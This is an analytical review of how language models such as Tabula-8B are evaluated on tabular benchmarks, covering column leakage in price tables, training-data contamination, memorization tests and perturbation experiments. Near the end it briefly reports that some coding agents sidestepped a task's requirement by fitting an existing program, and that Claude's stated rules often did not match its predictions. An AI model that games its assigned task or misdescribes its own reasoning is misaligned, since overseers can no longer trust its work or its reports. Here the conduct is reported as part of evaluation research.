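Some of the 18 tables probably also contain shortcuts, most clearly the salary table. The average also counts the insurance data four times. Counting it once and leaving out salaries gives 14 tables with a mean lift of about 33 points, so these two problems explain little of the difference. But someone who knows a country's name and the year can estimate its life expectancy without the other columns, and the earthquake table may have a column that nearly gives away its target. Tabula-8B may also have seen some of these tables in training, and Gorla and Puduppully searched for contamination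 only among its highest scores.

The claim about stock data should therefore be limited to the 26 tables in the comparison, where Tabula-8B's average advantage over Alpaca+Q comes from financial data. Nobody has made the comparison on the 18 removed tables, and Tabula-8B's high scores on them still need an explanation.

Even on the remaining tables, the two models tied only on average. Tabula-8B scored 55.7% on the table of billionaires, compared with 45.6% for Alpaca+Q, but Alpaca+Q led 37.0% to 27.6% on a table of American house prices. Differences like these cancel out in the average, so the tie isn't evidence that the two models had learned the same things.

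### A cleaner control

The most direct improvement would be to teach the quartile format on tables that contain no near copy of the target, after removing duplicates of any test table from the training data. If a model trained this way still scored about 76% on share prices, practice at copying could not explain that score. If its score fell to Alpaca's 37%, the current Alpaca+Q probably learned the shortcut along with the format.

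A second version could use the same number of questions from tables that do have near copies. The difference between the two models on price tables would estimate how much the shortcut training contributes. A third version could train the model on ordinary text, with questions such as which of four ranges contains a distance mentioned in a paragraph. That would teach the wording without tables, but it would also teach the model to match numbers to ranges.

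Researchers could keep all 46 quartile tables in the comparison and still score each one with a model that had not trained on it. They would divide the tables into five groups, train five versions of Alpaca+Q, each on a different set of four groups, and test each version on the remaining group. Copies of the same data, such as the insurance tables, would have to stay in the same group.

Reporting how often each model gives an invalid answer would also help. Suppose Alpaca wrote a valid range on only half of the Bitcoin rows but was usually right when it did. Its low score would then be a format problem. If nearly all its answers were valid and most were wrong, it would need to learn how to use the row. Both cases can produce the same accuracy, and the published scores don't distinguish them.

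## Shortcuts in the row versus memory of the dataset

A model that picks the right range for Bitcoin's closing price on 27 May 2019 may have read the answer from Adj Close, which is in the prompt, or remembered the price from its training data. Such memory depends on contamination, which means that the training data contains the test rows or the facts that answer them.

A model that copies Adj Close should do as well on next month's prices as on old ones, as long as the column is there, while one that relies on memory should fail on any day after its training data ends. The remedies also differ, because deleting old price tables from the training data would remove the memory, but the model could still copy the column.

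A model could score about 99% on price tables either by using the near copies of the target in each row or by recalling prices from the web, which has many records of what a share or a bitcoin cost on a given date. The score alone doesn't show which method the model used. If Tabula-8B still scored 99% on days after its training data ends, memory would not be the reason. Gorla and Puduppully suggest tests of this kind for models whose training data is secret, but they did not run one on Tabula-8B.

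### What the training collection contains

Instead, they searched Tabula-8B's training collection, T4, for rows from its ten best-scoring datasets. T4 contains millions of files in about 150 archives, too many to search in full. They looked for distinctive names, identifiers, column names and combinations of values.

| Test table | What they found in T4, with the answer |
|---|---|
| US women's labour force | all 753 rows |
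| Bitcoin prices | the row for 27 May 2019 in three parts of T4, and the row for 20 April 2021 in four |
| Four other price tables | one printed example from each |
| Pokémon | all 98 that the control model Alpaca had got wrong |

They also count the Peloton table as contaminated, because unrelated records in T4 pair one of its dates with the right weekday. That makes eight of the ten datasets contaminated, all except the Bundesliga and Udemy tables.

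The labour-force match is the most complete, and Gorla and Puduppully conclude that "the model has seen every evaluation example, including its label". But the copy in T4 appears to be the eight-column version of the data, which omits working hours. To use it, Tabula-8B would have to connect a prompt with more than 20 columns to a shorter row with different column names, which is much harder than checking whether working hours are above zero.

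The Pokémon match is also weaker evidence than it looks. Alpaca made 98 mistakes at 88.2% accuracy, so the table has roughly 830 rows. Alpaca+Q, which never trained on T4, scored 96.8% on the same table, or about 27 mistakes. It must therefore have been right on at least 70 of the 98 Pokémon that Alpaca missed. The base model, Llama 3-8B, had probably already memorized most of these types from web text during its original training, without needing T4.

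### Being in the collection is not the same as being learned

Tabula-8B trained on only part of T4, about 8% of the tokens and 1% of the rows by Gardner and colleagues' figures. A table that appears only once in T4 therefore probably wasn't in its training data.

Even if it did, the model might not have learned the answer, because training rewarded it only for predicting one randomly chosen column per table. Three of the eight columns in the short labour-force table have yes/no values, and the choice fell on a categorical column nine times in ten. Participation in the labour force would therefore have been the target about 30% of the time. Taking the higher figure of 8%, the chance that Tabula-8B practised predicting participation from one copy of this table is about

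0.08 × 0.30 = 0.024

or 2.4%. More copies would raise it.

For prices, the link is even weaker. A price table usually has six numeric columns, so the closing price would be the target about one time in six, and even then the model only had to predict a range. Tabula-8B could have seen the exact price in T4, 8,805.78 dollars, as a feature when predicting another column, but this training never rewarded the model for reproducing it.

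These estimates don't cover Llama 3-8B's original training on more than 15 trillion tokens. Meta has not disclosed that data, and such training normally teaches a model to predict every token, including prices. Memory from this stage could still contribute to Tabula-8B's scores. It wasn't enough on its own for the labour-force table, where Llama 3-8B scored 53.4%, below the 56.8% that a constant answer would have scored.

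The T4 search therefore shows that memory could explain the high scores. On the price and labour-force tables, reading one column is enough to explain them, whichever tables the training run included.

### Why copies are hard to find

Researchers usually look for contamination in text by searching for long identical strings. This works badly for tables because reordering the rows or columns breaks the match without changing the data. Different names and labels also break it. No long string would match between the two versions of the labour-force table, because the test's kids618 and nwifeinc columns are called k618 and inc in T4, and the answers are 1 and 0 in one version and "yes" and "no" in the other.

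Table titles can also be misleading. The table labelled as Yahoo stock lists a closing price of 2,887.89 for 11 September 2018. That was the S&P 500 share index's closing level that day, so a search for Yahoo's own share price would find no match.

Removing exact duplicate tables doesn't remove all repeated rows. Gardner and colleagues kept only one copy of each identical table, but the same Bitcoin days still appeared several times. Two price tables that end a month apart count as different tables, even if they share thousands of rows.

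Gorla and Puduppully acknowledge that a search like theirs can prove that contamination is present but not that it is absent. Because they looked only at the top scorers, it also can't show how common contamination is or how much it raises scores. If eight in ten of the low-scoring datasets were also in T4, finding eight of the top ten there would not help explain why those ten scored high. A random sample of all 165 datasets would have been more informative, especially if it included well-known tables on which Tabula-8B gained little.

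### Tabula-8B's own contamination check

Gardner and colleagues had already checked all five of their benchmarks for contamination by comparing column names instead of rows. Their looser test flags a benchmark table if any single table in T4 has all of its column names. The stricter test also requires the two tables to have the same number of columns.

The looser test flagged 50 of the 169 UniPredict datasets and the stricter one flagged 39. Across all 329 datasets, the counts were 102 and 62. Comparing scores on flagged and unflagged tables gave no sign that contamination had affected the Tabula-8B paper's overall findings. Tabula-8B's lead over XGBoost was larger on the unflagged tables, and accuracy had no clear relationship with the number of matching tables in T4.

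Comparing the lead over XGBoost is sensible because XGBoost is not pretrained on web data, and if one group of tables is easier, both methods should do better on it. The weakness is that the tables were sorted into groups by matching column names. Date, Open, High, Low, Close, Adj Close and Volume are standard names in price tables, so a table of Tesla shares would match a table of any other company's shares. The labour-force copy in T4 would not match, because its column names are different. The unflagged group, which Gardner and colleagues describe as tables "we know the model did not see in training", could therefore include contaminated ones.

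Errors in both directions make a real effect look smaller. Suppose contamination adds 10 points to a score, and that 60% of flagged tables and 20% of unflagged tables are truly contaminated. The expected difference between the groups is then only

(0.6 − 0.2) × 10 = 4 points

and other differences could easily hide it. Flagged tables tend to have generic column names, for example, which give a language model less to work with. There is also some doubt about how much of T4 the check covered, since the paper gives T4's size as 4 million tables in most places but 1.55 million in its account of this search.

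The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because contamination could explain several near-perfect scores without much changing an average over 329 datasets. When Gorla and Puduppully left out the five binary and categorical datasets they considered contaminated, Tabula-8B's mean lift fell from 6.5 to 4.3 points, while the median moved only from 0.0 to −0.1.

### Asking a model to continue the file

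Researchers can also prompt a model to test whether it has memorized a dataset, even when its training data is secret. In *Elephants Never Forget*, Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) developed four such tests for tables.

| Test | What the model receives | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Header | the first rows of the file | the next rows, as in the file |
| Row completion | several consecutive rows | the whole next row |
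| First token | the same as for row completion | the first token of the next row |
| Feature completion | one row with a value missing | the missing value |

They found that GPT-4 could write out two classic teaching datasets in full: Iris (measurements of 150 flowers) and Wine (chemical analyses of 178 wines). When they altered datasets so that the values no longer matched what a model might have memorized, accuracy fell by 6 percentage points. The drop gives some idea of how much memory can inflate a score, though the models and tables were different from those in the Tabula-8B evaluation.

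Numeric shortcuts are unlikely to cause false positives in the header and row tests. To continue the Bitcoin file, a model has to write an opening price such as 8674.072265625, and no column supplies those digits. Feature completion is more vulnerable because a model asked for a missing Adj Close value can copy the exact number from Close in the same row and appear to have memorized the table.

These tests can also miss useful memory. A model that knows Bitcoin cost about 8,800 dollars in late May 2019 would fail all four but still choose the right range. The altered datasets can miss memory too. If a researcher changes only the last few digits of each price, copying still gives the right range, so accuracy would stay high whether or not the model had also memorized the original table.

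In *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025) ran the four tests on six language models and concluded that the tests were too coarse. On Adult, a widely used table of incomes from the US census, no model completed any row or feature in 250 attempts. On Iris, Qwen-32B completed 182 of 250 rows and Llama-8B only 5. The tests include no rule for deciding how many completed rows indicate memorization.

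Their results also suggest a fault in how they ran or scored the tests. Every model, including Qwen-32B, got 0 out of 250 on the first-token test for Iris. They describe that test as the same task as row completion, with only the start of the answer scored. A model can't get 182 whole rows right while getting every first token wrong, so the zeros on other tables are weaker evidence than they appear.

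### Five-way questions on real and altered tables

Silvestri and colleagues propose multiple-choice questions instead, which can detect even partial knowledge of a table. A completion question gives the model a row with about a fifth of its features hidden and five options for the missing values. An existence question gives it five complete rows, four of them fabricated by changing a few values, and asks which one is real. The researchers favor unusual rows, which are harder to guess, and never hide the target.

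They ask the same questions about four versions of each table.

| Version | What changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Real | nothing | everything |
| Resampled | each column's values are redrawn independently | how common each value is |
| Renamed | codes replace column names and categories | the numbers and the links between columns |
| Value-swapped | another value from the same column's range replaces each value | the links between columns |

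Each version has 200 completion and 200 existence questions. The three baselines for these questions are guessing at random, picking the option with the most common values, and guessing with probabilities that depend on how common the values are.

The comparison between a model and a baseline uses McNemar's test, which counts only the questions that exactly one of them got right. Let *b* be the number that only the model got right and *c* the number that only the baseline got right. If the model were no better than the baseline, *b* and *c* would differ only by chance, like the numbers of heads and tails in *b* + *c* tosses of a fair coin. On Adult, Mistral-7B answered 88 of 200 completion questions correctly (44%), while random guessing gets about 40. If the two sets of right answers were unrelated, *b* would be about 70 and *c* about 22, and a fair coin would almost never give such an uneven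 split.

A model counts as contaminated if it beats random guessing on the real version at a significance level of 1%. The test detected contamination on four of the eight public datasets: Adult and Titanic for all six models in the final list, a credit-card table for five, and Iris for four. It found none on the other four public datasets or on an artificial table that no model could have seen. Those four include the Pima diabetes data, which UniPredict almost certainly includes eleven times, ten times as the same yes/no task and once with a different target column. Silvestri and colleagues caution that a negative result doesn't prove a model never saw the data.

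The positive results, which are the completion scores on Adult, also call for caution. Random guessing would get 20% there, and a model can beat that without remembering any row.

| Model | Real (%) | Resampled (%) | Renamed (%) | Value-swapped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 44 | 32 | 19 | 15 |
| Llama-8B | 48 | 39 | 21 | 18 |
| Llama-70B | 72 | 57 | 19 | 23 |

The resampled version contains practically no original rows, so a model can't answer by recalling them. Llama-70B still scored 57%, which is 37 points above chance, compared with 52 points above chance on the real table. It presumably chose values that are common among Americans or in this dataset. The two frequency-based baselines are meant to detect this, but the rule for declaring contamination doesn't require a model to beat them. In the full results, no score on the real Adult table is marked as beating them, though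 Qwen-32B's 81% on the credit-card table is.

The remaining difference between the real and resampled scores could come from memory or from ordinary inference. In one printed question, the row describes someone with a professional degree who works 67 hours a week and earns more than 50,000 dollars. Only one option gives a professional occupation, while the others combine farming or clerical work with ages from 37 to 84. Choosing the professional requires no memory of the row, and a tabular language model should make this kind of inference. Renaming the categories removes this clue, so the low scores on the renamed version don't show that the original success came from memory.

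A printed existence question can be answered using a shortcut inside the row. All five options describe a person with a bachelor's degree, but their numeric education codes are 8, 13, 8, 15 and 16. In Adult, a bachelor's degree always has code 13, so only one option can be real. A model that knows this coding can pick the real row without having memorized it, using much more limited knowledge of the dataset.

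On a price table, a numeric shortcut could cause a false positive on this test. If Adj Close is the hidden value, the row still includes Close, and the model can simply copy it. The altered versions would help reveal this. Copying would still work after renaming, which leaves numbers alone, and after swapping, which changes two identical columns in the same way, but it would stop working after resampling. A researcher who looked only at the verdict on the real version would wrongly report contamination. A table can also pass the test and still have a column that gives the target away, because the target is never the hidden value.

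The swapped version also has a problem in its definition. For a number *x* in a column that runs from *m* to *M*, the main text gives the new value as *M* − *x* − *m*, while the appendix gives *M* − *x* + *m*. Sepal lengths in Iris run from 4.3 to 7.9 centimetres. For a flower with a sepal of 5.1, the formulas give

main text: 7.9 − 5.1 − 4.3 = −1.5
appendix: 7.9 − 5.1 + 4.3 = 7.1

A negative length is impossible, so the appendix must have the intended formula. It reverses the column's values, so the largest becomes the smallest. But it doesn't fully meet the stated requirement that no value stay the same, because a value halfway between the smallest and largest maps to itself. In Iris that value is 6.1, which occurs in the data. If the experiments used the formula in the main text, some of the swapped values would be impossible, and low scores on that version would mean less.

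The verdicts also depend on how much of the row is hidden. When Silvestri and colleagues hid half the features instead of a fifth, some completion results changed from contaminated to clean, while some existence results changed the other way.

### Withholding every example of one class

*Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (Garnelo and Czarnecki, 2026) uses a test for memory that needs no altered values. Garnelo and Czarnecki had to rule out memory before they could study what limits language models on tables. They tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 19 small datasets.

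The probe has three steps:

1. Remove all rows of one class from the training examples, for example every flower of one of the three Iris species.
2. Give the model all the rows of the remaining classes, with their answers.
3. Ask it to classify the removed rows, and score its answers against the original labels.

A method that learns only from the examples can't predict a label that never appears in them, so it should score zero, as all eight conventional methods did. Claude Opus 4.6 recovered the missing labels almost perfectly on Iris and on a table of breast-cancer diagnoses, and to a large extent on Wine and a table of genuine and forged banknotes. Garnelo and Czarnecki classed all four datasets as memorized and dropped them from their main analysis.

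Memory is a plausible explanation, particularly for Iris and Wine, which GPT-4 could write out in full. But a language model, unlike the conventional methods, can also guess that a class is missing. In the prompt they print for their main benchmark, Garnelo and Czarnecki tell the model that labels are whole numbers starting from 0. If the probe used the same wording, a model that saw only the label 1 in the breast-cancer examples could infer that a label 0 exists and assign it to new rows that looked different from all the examples. In Iris, where the labels are 0, 1 and 2, a model that saw only 0 and 2 could infer that 1 was missing.

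This guess would work best where the classes are easy to tell apart, as they are in Iris, so it is hard to distinguish from memory using these results. A good control would be an artificial table with clearly separated classes and the same numbering. Claude Opus 4.6 could not have memorized such a table, so any score above zero would measure guessing.

Memory could also go undetected. A model might have memorized the original labels but use only those in the examples because it treats them as the only valid answers. It would then score zero despite having been trained on the data.

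On quartile tasks, the probe would fail for a simpler reason. Suppose a researcher removes every Bitcoin example in the top quarter, then asks about a day with an adjusted close of $56,473. A prompt in Tabula-8B's format still lists "greater than 20297.03" as an option, so a model can choose it by reading Adj Close. It would score close to 100% where the probe predicts zero, which would look like memory even if the model had never seen a Bitcoin price.

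## Changing the table to find out what a score depends on

A more direct way to find out how a model reaches an answer is to change one thing in the table and ask again. For example, altering the Adj Close column should change the model's answer about Bitcoin's price range if it reads the range from that column, but not if it has memorized the price for that date. This test can distinguish between explanations that fit the original score equally well.

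### Three changes to Tabula-8B's test tables

Gardner and colleagues ran three tests of this kind.

| Change | Tables | Average effect on Tabula-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one to five features | random sample of 32 | accuracy fell about as fast as XGBoost's, or more slowly |
| Rename the features X1, X2 and so on, and the target Y | UniPredict | 3 to 5 points lower with 16 solved examples, no difference with 32 |
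| Shuffle the columns | the same 32 | small drop |

Gardner and colleagues trained XGBoost on each table and ranked the features by how much it relied on them. They then deleted up to five features from Tabula-8B's prompts, starting with either the most important or the least important. For comparison, they tested XGBoost with the same features missing, after training it on data with random gaps so that it could handle missing values. When the prompt had more than eight examples, Tabula-8B did better without the least important features than with all of them. They concluded that Tabula-8B isn't brittle, because losing features causes only the expected drop in accuracy.

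Renaming the columns shows how much a model relies on their names. It can't rule out shortcuts, because most of those in UniPredict are in the values. After renaming, the Bitcoin row still contains four prices that a model could copy, the Peloton table still has a recognisable date, and the Pokémon table still has the Pokémon's names. Renaming should matter more for the labour-force table, where "The X2 is 1640" no longer identifies 1640 as a number of working hours. But the solved examples might still show that a zero in that column goes with the answer 0.

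Gardner and colleagues suggest that names stopped mattering at 32 examples because the model could learn more from the values. The difference in which tables were tested may also have contributed. Tabula-8B can take in only 8,192 tokens at once, so the 32-example comparison leaves out tables with long rows that were in the 16-example comparison.

After shuffling, the confidence intervals overlapped with the original ones at every number of examples tested. Gardner and colleagues suspect that the small drop came from losing helpful arrangements, such as neighbouring "high" and "low" columns in a stock table. Testing a price table on its own would help check this idea, but they report no such result. Shuffling should lower the score of a model that combines neighbouring columns, but not the score of one that copies Adj Close.

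### How an average can hide one decisive column

All three results are averages over many tables, and only a few of those tables contain share or cryptocurrency prices. Gardner and colleagues drew their 32 tables from about 320, and UniPredict's 11 price tables make up about 3% of that pool. A random sample of 32 would include one price table on average, and about 31% of such samples would include none.

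Suppose the sample did include one, and that removing its near copies of the target cut Tabula-8B's accuracy on it from 99% to 25%. The average over all 32 tables would fall by only

(99 − 25) ÷ 32 = 2.3 points

The average alone would not reveal that the score on one table had collapsed. The renaming result has the same problem. An average loss of 3 to 5 points over 169 tables could come from a small loss on every table, or from accuracy falling from 99% to 25% on seven to eleven tables and staying the same on the rest. Results for each table would show which happened.

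Feature removal has another weakness on price tables, because one near copy can replace another. Without Adj Close, a model can use Open, and its score may barely change until the last price column is gone. Someone who removed only the most important feature would wrongly conclude that the model didn't depend on any near copy.

Ranking the features with XGBoost doesn't solve this. Once XGBoost has learned to use Adj Close, the other prices add almost nothing, so it may rank them below the date or the trading volume. In the worst case, the one column left in the Bitcoin table after five removals would still be a price. A better test would remove all the near copies together, or retrain XGBoost and rank the features again after each removal.

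### Planting the answer in the table

Garnelo and Czarnecki took the opposite approach and added the answer to the table. A common explanation for language models' poor results on tables is that the models lose track of the columns when a table is written out row by row. If that explanation is right, a model should fail even when one of the columns contains the answer.

The experiments used the 11 small tables left after excluding those that Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to have memorized and those from which no method could learn anything. The model received about four-fifths of each table with the answers and had to predict the rest. The columns were labeled with numbers instead of names, so the model couldn't use the names' meaning. Scores are scaled so that 0 is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer and 1 is the accuracy of the best conventional method on the unaltered table.

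When the target was copied into a column among as many as 60 others, Claude scored at or near the maximum on most tables. It averaged 0.42 on the same tables without that column. Claude could therefore find the copied column by comparing the columns with the known answers, and then copy its values.

The planted test requires a slightly different skill from the Bitcoin table. In the Bitcoin table, the column names suggest where to look, but the model has to match a price to a range. The planted column contains the exact answer, but the column names don't help the model find it. Success on one test makes success on the other more plausible but doesn't guarantee it, especially since Garnelo and Czarnecki didn't test Tabula-8B.

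They also rounded all the numbers to one, four or eight decimal places, in case long strings of digits were the problem. Rounding made no difference to Claude or to any of the conventional methods.

A more drastic simplification had a large effect on other models. Ding (2026), in *Is It Still Worth Training a Classical Model*, replaced each number in six tables with its decile, from 0 (low) to 9 (high), and tested two small versions of GPT-4.1. On the three tables where the models had beaten chance, their performance fell towards chance. A logistic regression, a simple statistical model, trained on the same deciles lost at most 0.09 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. The deciles therefore kept most of the useful information, but the language models couldn't use it.

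A language model may get information from a blood-sugar reading of 148 that it can't get from "7 on a scale from 0 to 9". Rounding leaves the reading recognisable, which could be why it did no harm. But the two studies also differ in their models and in whether the columns had meaningful names, so the comparison doesn't settle whether this explanation is right. Ding's abstract attributes the models' success to recognisable column names, but hiding the names in the experiment had only weak and inconsistent effects.

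Ding doesn't interpret the collapse as proof of memorization, because a model that starts with a high score can drop further after any change. The same caution applies to the price tables, where Tabula-8B scores 99%. A drop in score after changing a table is informative only if some other method can still do well on the changed table, as the logistic regression did on the deciles.

### Adding columns without adding difficulty

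Of the explanations that Garnelo and Czarnecki tested, only the number of columns accounted for Claude's poor results. They varied it with random projection, which replaces a table's columns with new ones. Each new value is a weighted sum of all the original values in the row, with weights drawn at random for each new column:

new value = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

For example, a row with the values 2 and 5 and the weights 0.3 and 0.8 gets the new value 0.3 × 2 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.6. The researchers made versions of each table with one, two, four or more new columns, up to its original width. Wider versions keep more of the original information, so a good method should do at least as well on them as on narrower ones.

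| Experiment | Method | Change in score per added column | Correlation with number of columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random projection | Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.009 | −0.21 |
| Random projection | eight conventional methods | 0.000 to +0.012 | −0.01 to +0.32 |
| Planted answer | Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.002 | −0.17 |

With 16 or more projected columns, Claude did no better on most tables than always giving the most common answer. None of the eight conventional methods got worse as columns were added.

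Garnelo and Czarnecki call the planted-answer trend flat, although its correlation is almost as strong as that of the trend they call decisive. The difference is clearer in the slopes, which give a loss over 60 columns of about 0.12 with the answer planted and 0.54 under random projection. Because there is some loss even with the answer planted, their statement that Claude copies the column "without loss" is a little too strong. The planted-answer slope is also harder to interpret because they ran each table at only one width, so the wide and narrow tables differ in other ways.

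A second set of tables, from 20 artificial tasks, strengthens the result. In each task two numbers determine the answer, for example by placing a point inside or outside a circle. Garnelo and Czarnecki spread these two numbers over as many as 64 columns. Almost any two of these columns are enough to recover the original point, so Claude could have ignored the other 62. Its accuracy still fell rapidly, while that of the conventional methods held steady or improved.

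Extra columns of this kind hurt Claude's predictions because none of them gives the answer by itself. A price table also has redundant columns, but each one nearly gives the answer, so a model can use any of them and ignore the rest. A benchmark with many price tables rewards finding and copying a column, which Claude did well, and hides how badly it combined columns.

This can even put the wrong model first. Suppose a quarter of the tables in a benchmark contain a near copy of the target, about the same share as price tables among UniPredict's quartile tasks. One model scores 99% on those tables and 50% on the rest, and another scores 80% and 55%. (These figures are invented.) Their averages are

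0.25 × 99 + 0.75 × 50 = 62.3%
0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 55 = 61.3%

The model that is better at combining features comes second because it is worse at copying.

### How far the result extends

The evidence about the number of columns comes mainly from one model. Garnelo and Czarnecki also tested Qwen3-235B, but only on the artificial tasks in their original two-column form. The largest of the 11 tables had 690 rows. Each reply had to finish within 60 seconds and 16,000 tokens, which left limited room for calculation. The prompt also included a leftover instruction about "True" and "False" labels, although the labels were whole numbers. This instruction could have confused the model, but it was the same at every table width, so it is unlikely to explain the decline.

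Garnelo works for Fundamental Technologies, which builds models for tables. The paper recommends purpose-built models and cites the company's own white paper in support, so the finding favors her employer's product. But the researchers publish the exact prompt and the settings of every conventional method, so the work is easy to repeat. Nobody appears to have published a repeat on a newer language model.

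They also prevented Claude from running code. Many models can now write a program that fits a conventional method to the table, so that the method combines the columns instead of the language model. *TopBench* (Ji, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested several models with and without this ability. A typical question describes a 51-year-old man and asks what his medical insurance will cost, given a table of other people's charges. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and give partial credit for numbers close to the right answer.

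| Model | Text only | With Python |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Instruct | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 0.44 | 0.57 |

Being able to run code helped some models and hurt others. Qwen3-Instruct often used it to search the table for an answer that wasn't there instead of building a predictor. Models scored higher on average when they trained a predictor than when they only looked up or summarised data. A combination of conventional methods, given the target and the features to use, scored 0.76. Ji and colleagues conclude that models often fail because they don't recognise that a question calls for prediction.

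Newer agents do better when the task is clearly prediction. In *TabFM-Auto* (2026), an agent based on Gemini 3.8 Flash had six hours to train models of its choice, and it outperformed individually tuned decision-tree ensembles by blending several of those models. *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (2026) reports that the strongest language models did well with their own coding tools on seven tables with 250 examples each, while smaller ones did not. Some agents fitted an existing learning program instead of building a model themselves as required, and the researchers had to detect and correct those runs.

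Code may therefore remove much of the difficulty with wide tables, but it doesn't fix a benchmark's leakage. With enough rows, XGBoost scores 100% on the Bitcoin table, so an agent that fits an XGBoost model would also benefit from the near copies. To learn what the agent's score depends on, researchers would still have to remove those columns and run the agent again.

Asking the model which column it used is simpler than changing the table, but its answer may not be reliable. Garnelo and Czarnecki asked Claude to state its rule on each of the 20 artificial tasks. The stated rule did not match the data on 14 of them, including four where Claude's predictions were largely right.

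### An experiment to separate copying from memory

Gorla and Puduppully based their argument for numeric leakage on the contents of the rows. They did not remove or alter any columns to measure how much Tabula-8B's score depends on the leakage, and no one else appears to have published such a measurement.

One could measure this by starting with the Bitcoin row for 27 May 2019 and multiplying its prices by a constant, which keeps their proportions realistic. The date and the answer options would stay the same.

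| Column | Original | Multiplied by 4 | Multiplied by 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 2019-05-27 | 2019-05-27 | 2019-05-27 |
| Open | 8,674.07 | 34,696.29 | 433.70 |
| High | 8,907.17 | 35,628.70 | 445.36 |
| Low | 8,668.71 | 34,674.82 | 433.44 |
| Adj Close | 8,805.78 | 35,223.11 | 440.29 |
| Range containing all four prices | 7,697.92 to 20,297.03 | above 20,297.03 | below 764.11 |

When the prices are multiplied by 4, a model that reads them should choose the top range, while a model that relies on its memory of the date should still choose the original range. The test should leave out trading volume, because it also falls in the top range and a model that mistakenly used it would appear to be copying a price. Multiplying the prices by 0.05 instead moves them to the bottom range, which would expose a model that simply favors the top one.

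This change alone can't show whether the model copies Adj Close or pools all the prices. Other versions of the row can, as the next table shows. "Original" means the range from 7,697.92 to 20,297.03, and "top" means above 20,297.03. A dash means the model would have to guess.

| What the row contains | Model copies Adj Close | Model pools the prices | Model recalls the price for the date |
|---|---|---|---|
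| Date and original prices | original | original | original |
| Date and all four prices × 4 | top | top | original |
| Date and all four prices, but only Adj Close × 4 | top | original | original |
| Date, Open, High and Low × 4, no Adj Close | – | top | original |
| Adj Close × 4 alone | top | top | – |
| Date alone | – | – | original |
| Date and the previous day's prices, unaltered | the previous day's range | the previous day's range | the actual day's range |

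A model that normally copies Adj Close might use Open instead when Adj Close is missing. It would then choose the top range in the fourth version, which would confirm that deleting exact copies does not remove the shortcut.

The version with the previous day's prices is a genuine forecast. On most days it wouldn't distinguish between the explanations, because the price stays in the same range as the day before. It would do so on days when the price crosses a cut point, because a model that copies would give the previous day's range and be wrong, while a model that remembers the date would be right. The table probably has only a few dozen such days, but testing on them requires no invented prices. Accuracy over all days would also show how well copying works in a forecast with no illegitimate columns.

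A solved example from June 2019 would give a strong hint about the price in May 2019, so a model given only the date could answer without having memorized anything. The examples should therefore come from other years. They should also have the same columns as the row being tested, and researchers should repeat the test without any examples.

A single row proves little, so the experiment should cover several hundred, with the prices in each moved to a randomly chosen range other than the original one. Let *c* be the share of answers that match the altered prices and *m* the share that match the original range. Suppose the model reads the prices on a share *p* of the rows, recalls the date on a share *q*, and guesses evenly among the four ranges on the rest. Then

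*c* = *p* + (1 − *p* − *q*) ÷ 4
*m* = *q* + (1 − *p* − *q*) ÷ 4

and solving for *p* and *q* gives

*p* = (3*c* + *m* − 1) ÷ 2
*q* = (*c* + 3*m* − 1) ÷ 2

If 70% of answers matched the altered prices and 26% matched the original range, for example, the model would be reading the prices on 68% of rows and recalling the date on 24%. These figures would be estimates, because the model's guesses may not be spread evenly across the answer options.

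In the altered rows, the Adj Close value conflicts with any price the model has memorized for the row's date, so the model's answers show which source it follows. A model that follows Adj Close may still have memorized the prices, and the date-alone version tests for that directly. If Tabula-8B scored well on both the date alone and Adj Close alone, either source could explain its original score, and the altered rows would show which one usually determines its answer.

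The experiment would need little computing, because Gardner and colleagues have released both the model and the test tables. They estimate that testing Tabula-8B on one table with eight different numbers of examples takes about four GPU-hours, using up to 128 rows each time. Testing seven versions of the Bitcoin table with four examples each should take a similar amount.

Researchers could also run the same test on the control model Alpaca+Q, which scored 82.9% on the Bitcoin table. If contamination explains Tabula-8B's 16-point lead, the lead should disappear when the prices no longer match the date, and Tabula-8B should do better than Alpaca+Q when given only the date. If the lead instead comes from more practice at matching numbers to ranges, Tabula-8B should keep most of it on the altered prices.

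## Screening datasets and reporting scores

Altering the rows of the Bitcoin table would show what one model depends on in one table. People who assemble benchmarks need a quicker check that they can apply to hundreds of tables before anyone tests a model. Some run simple methods on each table to see whether it is too easy, but these methods can miss even an exact copy of the target. Others read the table's documentation.

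### The rule against perfect prediction

OpenML is a public repository of datasets and test results. *OpenML Benchmarking Suites* (2017) describes an early curated collection, OpenML100, and lists limits on size and class balance but no rule against easy tasks. The later OpenML-CC18, with 72 datasets, has two such rules, according to *Data vs classifiers, who wins?* (2021). No single feature may classify a dataset perfectly, and no decision tree may reach 100% in tenfold cross-validation. In that procedure, a researcher divides the rows into ten parts and tests each part with a model trained on the other nine.

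The Bitcoin table could pass the decision-tree rule even if it includes Adj Close. Like XGBoost, a decision tree has to learn the cut points from the training rows, and it normally places each threshold halfway between the nearest training values on either side. If the row just below a cut point is in the test set, the threshold moves down and may end up on the wrong side of that row.

Let *g* be the gap between the two closing prices on either side of a cut point, *l* the next gap below and *r* the next gap above. The tree misclassifies the row just below the cut point if *l* > *g*, and the row just above it if *r* > *g*. It makes no mistake there only if *g* is the largest of the three gaps, which happens about one time in three if their sizes are random. The chance of a perfect result at all three cut points is therefore about

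(1/3)³ = 1/27, or 4%

On average, the tree would make about three mistakes in 3,228 rows and score 99.9%, so the table would probably pass.

Whether the single-feature rule catches Adj Close depends on how curators apply it. If they compare the columns directly, they will see that Adj Close repeats the target. But *Importance of Tuning Hyperparameters of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2020) describes the rule as a test of whether a model based on one feature performs perfectly. A model that has to learn the cut points would make the same few mistakes as the tree, so this test would miss Adj Close.

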